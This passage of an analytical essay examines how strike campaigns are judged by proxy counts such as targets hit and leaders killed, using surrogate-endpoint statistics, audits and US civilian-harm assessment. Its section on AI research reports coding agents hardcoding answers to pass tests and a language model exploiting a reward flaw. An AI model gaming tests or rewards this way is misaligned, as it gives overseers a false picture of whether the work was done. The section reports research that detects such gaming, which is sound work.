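| Unattainable aim | Prewar intelligence estimates that no air campaign could topple the government or keep the strait open | Estimates that gave a different air campaign a good chance |
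| Shifting aims | Successive orders that changed the objectives, with target lists that lagged behind | One stable set of written objectives behind the changing speeches |
| Poor plan | A plan that ignored the likely closure of the strait, or overruled warnings about it | A plan that prepared for the closure and failed anyway |

Records linking each target to an objective would be especially useful. If most of the 13,000 targets served the goal of destroying the navy and missile forces, the campaign may have done roughly what its planners intended, and the mistake was expecting political collapse to follow. If staff added targets mainly to keep up the pace, there would be a much stronger case that the campaign relied on a bad measure.

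The April ceasefire weakens the simplest version of that case. Trump made it conditional on the opening of the strait, so by then he was judging Iran's conduct by something other than the number of targets hit. The explanations can also be true at the same time. When an aim is out of reach, the number of targets struck may be the only figure that improves every day, and officials under pressure to show progress have good reason to quote it.

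## How a gap between measure and aim can be detected

Medical researchers often cannot wait long enough to learn whether a treatment lengthens lives, so they measure something that changes sooner, such as tumor size. They call this measure a surrogate endpoint because it stands in for the true endpoint, the outcome that matters to patients. In a campaign meant to reduce violence, the number of leaders killed is a similar surrogate.

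A treatment can improve a surrogate and still make the outcome worse, even when a better surrogate goes with a better outcome. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. For example, people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and in the 1980s doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppress such heartbeats. In 1989 the investigators in a randomized trial withdrew both drugs because patients taking them were dying more than twice as often as patients taking a placebo.

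### Leaders killed as a surrogate endpoint

The statistician Ross Prentice, in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), proposed a strict definition. A measure deserves the name "surrogate" only if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, sets out the criteria that researchers use to check this. For a strike campaign they would be:

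1. The campaign changes the level of violence.
2. The campaign changes the number of leaders killed.
3. Violence varies with the number of leaders killed.
4. For anyone who knows how many leaders died, knowing whether there was a campaign does not improve a prediction of violence.

The fourth criterion is the demanding one, because it requires the campaign to affect violence only through leaders' deaths. Strikes also frighten survivors, kill bystanders and drive fighters into other districts. In a simple linear model:

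change in violence = effect per leader killed × extra leaders killed + effect by all other routes

Suppose a province loses one leader a year to arrests and feuds, and has 20 attacks a month. A strike campaign raises the losses to four a year. Each extra loss cuts attacks by one a month, but anger over civilian deaths adds five in total. The net change is −3 + 5 = 2, so the province now has 22 attacks a month. Provinces that lose more leaders have fewer attacks, both among those with strikes and among those without. The measure therefore meets the first three criteria, and an analyst who checked only those would approve it, even though the campaign raised both leader losses and attacks.

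Strikes can also help a campaign in ways other than killing leaders. Mir and Moore attributed most of the fall in violence in Pakistan's tribal areas to militants' fear of strikes. If they are right, the number of leaders killed greatly understated what the drones achieved there.

The paradox can arise even if strikes affect violence only by killing leaders. Killing the commander of a disciplined group might reduce attacks, while killing a gang boss starts a fight over who succeeds him. If commanders outnumber gang bosses, the average leader's death reduces violence, but a campaign that mostly kills gang bosses will still increase it.

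Data can refute the fourth criterion but cannot prove it, since a small study may fail to detect the other routes. Medical researchers learn more by comparing many hospitals or trials to see whether larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the outcome. One of Molenberghs's examples had 190 patients at 36 centers, with eyesight after a year as the true outcome. Johnston's 90 guerrilla campaigns are the closest equivalent in war, but governments were not randomly assigned to try to kill rebel leaders. A surrogate that works for one treatment may also fail for another. Arrests kill few bystanders, so evidence that arresting leaders reduces violence doesn't validate a count of leaders killed from the air.

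### Variation that reveals an effect

A natural experiment can show what strikes do to the true outcome, and the variation it needs can come from several sources.

| Source of variation | Comparison | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance misses | Groups whose leader died and groups whose leader escaped | The effect of the death | The effect of living under the campaign |
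| Arbitrary cutoffs | Places just above and just below a line | The effect of extra fire on borderline cases | Targets that planners would have hit anyway |
| Staggered timing | Units that receive a tool or rule early and units that receive it late | The effect of the tool or rule | What happens after everyone has it |

The evidence on leaders in Pakistan came from chance misses, and that on bombing in Vietnam from the rounding of hamlet scores. Staggered timing, the third source of evidence, is the easiest to arrange on purpose. Suppose headquarters wants to give new targeting software to 20 units but can equip only ten at first, so it draws lots to decide which ten. Before delivery, inspectors find errors in 12 of every 100 target nominations in both groups. Six months later, they find errors in 9 of every 100 from the units with the software and 11 of every 100 from the rest.

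effect of the software = (9 − 12) − (11 − 12) = −2 errors per 100 nominations

Using a before-and-after comparison, headquarters would have credited the software with the whole drop of three. Comparing equipped units with waiting ones can still give a wrong estimate if the waiting units learn from the equipped ones. Headquarters has to collect the data during the rollout, because once every unit has the software, no units are left for comparison.

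Governments usually change their rules everywhere at once, which makes the effects much harder to find. In May 2013, President Barack Obama announced a US rule requiring "near certainty" that a strike would not harm civilians. *Double Standards* (2021) tries to estimate how the rule affected civilian casualties in Pakistan. Strikes were also becoming less frequent in those years, so simply comparing casualties before and after the announcement could not isolate the rule's effect.

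There are strict ethical limits on creating such variation. Nobody may fire at a randomly chosen person, or miss on purpose, as an experiment. Unlike patients in a trial, people who live under drones have not agreed to take part.

Commanders can randomize scarce safeguards more easily than strikes. If specialists have time to review only 50 of 100 equally urgent nominations, a lottery is at least as fair as taking the first 50, and it shows how many errors a review catches. A lottery that delayed some strikes by a few weeks would reveal more about the effects of strikes, but a target might carry out an attack during the delay. Such a lottery would be defensible only for targets who pose no imminent threat, and critics could reasonably ask why a force needs to kill such people at all.

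### How much 45 strikes can show

Even a perfect lottery teaches little if it covers few strikes. Rigterink's main comparison had 15 hits and 30 misses. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome, such as a group's attacks in a given month. If the 45 outcomes are independent, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

σ × √(1/15 + 1/30) = σ × √0.1 ≈ 0.316σ

By the usual standard, a difference is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For a study to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect must therefore be at least

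(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.316σ ≈ 0.89σ

Groups in Rigterink's data averaged seven attacks a month after a miss. If the standard deviation were eight (an invented figure), an effect of 0.89σ would be about seven attacks. This simple comparison would then reliably detect the effect of a leader's death only if the death doubled his group's attacks or ended them.

| True effect | Chance of detecting it with 15 hits and 30 misses | Strikes needed for 80% power, with two misses for every hit |
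|---|---|---|
| 0.3σ | 16% | About 390 |
| 0.5σ | 35% | About 140 |
| 0.9σ | 81% | About 45 |

Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With these numbers, only an estimate above 0.62σ is significant, so if the true effect is 0.3σ, every significant estimate in the right direction will be at least twice the true size. A result that is not significant may be compatible with a large benefit or a large harm, so researchers should report the range of effects compatible with the data instead of saying that the strikes had no effect.

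Panel data, which follow the same groups over many months, allow a study to detect smaller effects from the same strikes. If adjusting for differences between groups and between months, as Rigterink did, accounts for 64% of the variance, the remaining standard deviation is 0.6σ, and the smallest effect the study can reliably detect falls to about 0.53σ.

Averaging six months after each strike helps too, but by less than one might expect, because a violent month usually follows another violent month. If the noise in any two of those months has a correlation of 0.5, the six months contain as much information as 1.7 independent ones:

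6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7

That would lower the detectable effect to about 0.41σ. However, panel data do not increase the number of leaders killed, and several of the strikes Rigterink studied targeted the same man. The adjustments also require choices that can change the result, as happened when she replaced shared monthly levels with separate trends for each group.

### Warning signs during a campaign

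A headquarters has to make decisions long before it has 390 strikes to analyze. It can still watch for signs that its count is diverging from its aim, as long as it knows what else could cause each sign.

| Warning sign | What it may mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The count of strikes or leaders rises while violence stays flat | The strikes do not reduce violence | The strikes are holding back a rise, or their effect takes longer |
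| Each additional strike achieves less | The force has run out of valuable targets | Earlier strikes succeeded, and the remaining targets are still worth hitting |
| The group replaces leaders faster | It has adapted to losing them | It is appointing weak men in a hurry, or announcing successors sooner for propaganda |
| Violence rises in other places, against other victims or by other groups | Displacement | A separate conflict has grown, or reporting there has improved |
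| Staff change a definition or drop a measure | Someone is hiding bad news | Staff are correcting an error, or the strategy has changed |

An average can understate how far returns have fallen. Suppose a force kills 10 recognized leaders with 20 strikes in one quarter and 12 with 60 strikes in a later one. Its average has dropped from one leader for every two strikes to one for every five, but the 40 extra strikes added only two leaders, or one for every twenty. Whether to keep making the extra strikes depends on that lower rate and on what the two leaders were worth.

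Analysts who measure how long a group takes to replace a leader should record both the date it names a successor and some sign that he is in charge, such as fighters obeying his orders. They should also include posts that are still vacant, because averaging only the filled posts leaves out the hardest ones to fill and makes the group seem to recover faster than it does.

A change of definition is the easiest sign to check, provided staff keep a dated record of every change. If a new definition of "leader" doubles the count, anyone who reads the record can see that the campaign did not suddenly improve.

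A headquarters that watches five signs every month will have many false alarms. If each sign has a 5% chance of appearing by chance, and the signs are independent, at least one will appear in 23% of months and in 95% of years. A single sign is therefore a good reason to investigate but a poor reason to end a campaign. Requiring two signs in the same month lowers the monthly rate to 2.3% and the yearly rate to 24%. In practice the signs are related, because an enemy offensive can set off several at once.

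The investigation should begin by comparing districts where drones strike with similar districts where they don't. If violence is flat in the first group but has doubled in the second, the strikes may be working well. If it is flat in both, the strikes have had no visible effect, despite the rising count.

### Independent assessment and audit

Rewarding units for their results on a measure makes that measure less reliable, so headquarters should have outsiders collect data on some outcomes and should not use that data to set any unit's target list, budget or ranking. The data could come from hospital records, surveys by an outside firm and a national statistics office's death counts. Commanders would see the results for the campaign as a whole but could not use them to reward particular units.

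Stumborg and colleagues urge independent and randomized measures. They also advise organizations to test proposed measures in a war game or with a red team, a group that looks for weaknesses. For a count of leaders killed, the red team would work out how to raise the number without weakening the enemy. It might record the dead as higher-ranking than they were, or count the same man twice under different names. Headquarters could then tighten the definition before anyone's career depended on the count. The researchers admit that such work burdens managers who are already short of time and money, while the harm it prevents comes later and may go unnoticed. They recommend making it part of a process that organizations already require, such as peer review.

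Some effects of a strike do not appear in strike reports. In March 2012, a US drone strike on Khanfar Mountain in southern Yemen killed 18 al-Qaeda fighters and, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, no civilians. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* reports that about one in twenty civilians near the strike left the area within 24 hours. Some may have feared a wider battle between the government and al-Qaeda, so their departure does not show that the strike was a mistake. But a staff that counted only deaths would have recorded no harm to civilians.

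Another check is to audit a random sample of the reported dead. Auditors should draw the sample themselves, because a unit that chooses its own cases will offer its best ones. They should also determine who each person was before they see the unit's label. Suppose that a force reports 1,000 enemies killed and auditors examine 100 of the deaths. They confirm 45 as fighters and 15 as civilians, and cannot identify the other 40. Civilians then make up between 15% and 55% of the sample, and sampling error widens the range for all 1,000 by another 7 to 10 points at each end. The force's count does not show this uncertainty.

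*Improving Lethal Action* (Larry Lewis, 2014) says that under international humanitarian law, assessors should classify a person as a civilian when in doubt, and that US forces in Afghanistan did so. The official who leaked the Haymaker documents described the opposite rule, which counted unidentified men of fighting age as enemies. Different units may have followed different rules, or practice may have departed from policy. An independent audit could have established which was the case, and Lewis recommends that reviewers examine both the classification policy and how it is applied to particular strikes.

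He also recommends using rates instead of totals. If civilian casualties fall by 10% while the number of operations falls by half, the total looks like progress, but average civilian casualties per operation have risen by 80% (0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8). In a yearly "report card", he grades a campaign on two aims of the 2013 policy, success against senior leaders and fewer civilian casualties. Using public data for 2012 to 2014, he found that only one case, Pakistan in 2013, improved on both. In Yemen, success against senior leaders fell throughout the period, and the rate of civilian casualties rose in 2013 and 2014.

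The report card is simple enough for a busy official to use, but it compares each year only with the one before, and a handful of strikes can change a grade by chance. It also measures success only by whether a strike killed its target. Lewis recognizes this and calls for a separate intelligence assessment of how strikes affected the threat, including the plots they disrupted. That assessment comes closer to measuring the aim, but it relies on the judgment of agencies that may have carried out the strikes. He therefore wants an independent team with full access to operational data to run the whole review.

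Lewis's best evidence that such reviews help comes from Afghanistan. Commanders there issued several directives to reduce civilian casualties from 2007 onward, with little effect. A 2009 version worked better because the commander pushed it hard, and a 2010 version, rewritten to include lessons from past incidents, worked better still. Special operations forces then reduced civilian casualties while improving their success rate. The evidence only compares results before and after, and Lewis worked on the reviews he praises. But it contradicts the assumption that protecting civilians must make strikes less effective.

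The reviews also had to work from poor records. Most of the useful information came from investigations that commanders had ordered to determine fault, and different investigators asked different questions. Lewis recommends asking a standard set of questions after every strike so that analysts can find causes that recur across incidents, even those that don't stand out in any single case.

### Stop conditions written in advance

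A review changes little if officials can always explain away its results. In medical trials, an independent board monitors the data and applies rules that the investigators wrote before the trial began. A government could write similar rules before a campaign, when nobody yet has a failure to defend. The rules would have to name the outcome to be measured, what it will be compared with, the date of the review and the person who decides.

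Such a rule might state that if, after 60 strikes, independent reviewers recognize fewer than one in ten of those killed as leaders, the force will stop striking anyone below the highest rank. It might also state that the whole campaign will end unless the president renews it in writing if attacks in the struck districts have not fallen relative to similar districts within nine months. If the campaign ends by default, someone has to argue for continuing it. Otherwise critics have to prove that it has failed, which the power calculation shows is very hard.

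Repeated checks raise the risk of a false positive. An analyst who tests accumulating data ten times, each time at the 5% level, has about a 19% chance of finding a significant effect where none exists. Boards that monitor medical trials therefore require much stronger evidence at early checks. Analysts of a strike campaign could do the same for claims of both success and failure.

An enemy who knows the rule may try to trigger it. If a campaign ends when attacks exceed 30 a month, militants have a reason to attack more often. A rule based on a comparison between districts is harder to exploit, and a government could file the exact threshold with a legislative committee instead of publishing it. The rule also needs an exception for strikes that would prevent an imminent attack. Reviewers should count how often commanders use the exception, because a force under pressure will be tempted to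 call every target an imminent threat.

### American civilian-harm assessment in 2025 and 2026

Officials want to know what strikes do, but Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that current practices limit their ability to find out. The United States began building a system for part of this work in 2022. The Pentagon's plan for civilian harm had 11 objectives and 133 actions, and called for dedicated staff, a training and research center and a common database. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had mostly completed seven objectives by February 2025 and partly completed the other four (DoD OIG, 2026). The database was due to open in October 2025.

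Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) describes a poll in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth offered commanders three options for the civilian-protection program: cut its staff by 65%, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish it. Nine commands chose the 65% cut, and two rejected all three options and asked to keep the whole program. Central Command warned that cuts would lead to more misidentified targets and make its lethal operations less efficient. The Army's civilian leadership considered the program redundant.

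Hegseth cut civilian protection staff across the department from just under 200 to about two dozen, and the research center shrank from 40 people to nine. Central Command had one such staff member left when it began bombing Iran. The Army stopped paying for the database before it opened. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation for 13,629 munitions used in Iran. He added that the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals.

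The staff cuts reduced the government's ability to learn from the strike on the school in Minab, and officials told The Intercept that the remaining staff could not investigate it. There is no proof in the cuts themselves that a larger staff would have prevented the strike. Meanwhile, the center developed an AI assistant that cut the time for civilian assessments by 97% in an army exercise. Like most published results for Maven, this figure measures speed and does not show whether the faster assessments were as accurate.

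The official civilian toll for 2025 shows the limits of a weak system for counting casualties. The Pentagon reported to Congress that US operations killed 153 civilians and injured 243 that year. The official figure for 2024 was two deaths. Singh and Ali (2026) report that all of the 2025 casualties came from three strikes in Yemen, and that Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents there in February 2026.

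| Source | Civilians killed in Yemen in spring 2025 |
|---|---|
| Pentagon | 153 |
| Costs of War | 208 |
| Airwars | At least 224 |

The Costs of War project at Brown University drew on visits to strike sites by Mwatana, a Yemeni human rights group. The official figure is about 70% of the outside counts, so the government acknowledges civilian deaths but counts them incompletely. The figure also depends on who is defined as a civilian. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the total excludes everyone killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The government and its critics disagree about whether those people were civilians, and a reader who saw only the total would not know about the dispute.

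The civilian-harm program also had measurement problems before the cuts. Its steering committee tracked the 133 actions on a dashboard where offices reported their own progress, and an official in the Pentagon's policy office told the inspector general that the data were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff replied that it had checked documents from the commands, but the inspector general could not verify this. A count of completed actions is a measure of performance, and relying on it made the program vulnerable to Goodhart's law too.

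By August 2026 the government was considering a partial reversal. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, had proposed a staff of 70, and the plan would move the research center from the Army to the Joint Staff. Commanders supported it. But *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that in September the United States sent no delegation when a civilian-protection group it had helped to found met at NATO headquarters. Even a full restoration would cover only civilian harm. No comparable office has the job of checking whether strikes reduce violence or bring a settlement closer.

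### Detection methods from AI research

AI developers face a similar problem when a model's score rises during training and they need to know whether the model has improved at the intended task. Several of their methods could also be used to evaluate strikes.

One way to detect a gap is held-out evaluation, which tests a model on material it could not have optimized for. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 programming problems with tests, but hid 30% of the tests for each problem, up to a maximum of ten. An agent that copies the answers to the visible tests should fail the hidden ones. On the 145 clearly specified problems, three commercial agents produced nine solutions that passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Four of the nine were honest attempts. Three other solutions passed every test using shortcuts that did not solve the general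 problem.

AI judges that read the code did better. On the clear problems, GPT-5, one of the judges, raised one false alarm and caught all the confirmed cases, though there were only 12. The researchers did not manually review every solution the judges cleared, so they may have missed some cheating. The military equivalent of reading the code is to investigate how a unit got its results as well as checking the totals.

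Gabor and colleagues also found that cheating depended on whether honest work could succeed. OpenAI's agent wrote the expected answers directly into its code on one of the 145 clear problems and on four of the other nine, which were ambiguous or had faulty tests, so a correct solution could fail. The sample is tiny, but the pattern is plausible for people too, because officers have the strongest reason to inflate results when they must show ones that no honest effort can produce.

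A costlier reference measure can date the moment when a proxy goes wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built such a divergence on purpose. They trained a small language model on a score with a known flaw:

proxy reward = clean judge's score + 0.5 if the answer has a certain feature

The feature might be a particular word or a sentence praising the model's own answer. Because the researchers recorded the clean score separately, they could see when the model began to optimize for the bonus. They dated the onset to the first step at which the gap between the proxy and clean scores and the feature's frequency among the top-scoring answers had both crossed their thresholds. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common onset step. A headquarters that requires two warning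 signs before it acts would be using the same logic.

The model exploited the flaw in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally started sooner when the feature had accompanied good answers early in training, though six cases are too few to establish a rule. If the same holds for armies, the measures most at risk are those that once accompanied good work, as raids did in the earlier example of a unit rewarded for them.

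A model trained on medical questions with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on a health test, down from 42.8 before training, while a model trained without the bonus scored 47.4. On a general test that also used an AI judge, some of the corrupted models showed little or no decline. Wang and colleagues suggest that this second judge gave high scores to the same patterns. Two agencies that assess a strike from the same drone video could similarly agree because the video misled them both, so an independent reference needs different evidence as well as different people.

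Researchers also plant opportunities to cheat in test tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes how to build in known exploits so that software can detect with certainty when a model uses one. During an exercise, an armed force could slip fictitious nominations with known faults into the review queue, such as a building that became a school after the last photograph. The share that reviewers catch would show how well a 20-second check detects such faults, without putting anyone at risk.

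Detectors also need testing on unfamiliar cases. *RH-Detect* (2026) evaluates them on transcripts from sources excluded from their training, because a detector trained on one collection's typical cheats may miss others. Warning signs drawn from the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan have the same weakness. They fit those wars partly because people chose them with those wars in mind.

Finally, developers limit optimization. They penalize a model for moving too far from its original behavior, or stop training when the reference score begins to fall. A command could similarly tie its pace of strikes to how many it can investigate. If it requires a full investigation of one strike in five, and its investigators can complete 30 a month, it could carry out at most 150 strikes a month. Such a cap would be dangerous in a war of survival, where a pause could let an enemy army through, but it suits a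 long campaign in which the suspects will still be there the next month.

### Slow outcomes and published measures

A commander could object that none of this measures progress toward the political aim. A war ends only once, perhaps after ten years, and people then disagree about why it ended. Local truces, prisoner exchanges and the concessions that Schroden wanted to track in Afghanistan are quicker signs of political progress, but they are also surrogates. A group may agree to a truce only to rearm.

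Forecasts can partly avoid the delay. The officers who asked to kill Qari Munib in Afghanistan predicted that attacks would fall and that a backlash was unlikely. If every request included a probability and a date, reviewers could check hundreds of predictions without waiting for the war to end. Suppose 100 requests each give an 80% chance that attacks in the district will fall within six months. If attacks fall in 55 of those districts, the officers were overconfident. If they also fall in 52 of 100 similar districts without strikes, there is little sign that the strikes helped. The margin of error on this three-point difference is about 14 points, so the test could rule out a large benefit but not a modest one.

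Statistics cannot resolve disagreement about the aim. Civilian leaders can at least write down their competing aims before the campaign and report progress on each separately. Combining the aims into a single index would hide the conflict in the weight given to each, and officials could later change the weights to suit the results.

Publishing a measure brings a different danger, since both sides can then manipulate it. After a Taliban bomb accidentally exploded in a city in southern Afghanistan, the group blamed a coalition air strike. Lewis reports that local people still believed this a year later, partly because the coalition had responded badly. An enemy who knows that civilian deaths could end a campaign has more reason to invent them or to hide among civilians. This is an argument for having investigators who can establish what happened, since a force can't refute false allegations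 without checking them.

Secrecy protects a measure from manipulation but lets a government hide bad results. A workable compromise would be to publish the broad aims and name the body responsible for assessing them, while keeping some indicators and the sampled locations secret until after each reporting period. An independent office would hold a sealed, dated copy of the full plan from the start and release it with the results when the period ended. Outsiders could then check whether officials had dropped a measure after seeing its results.
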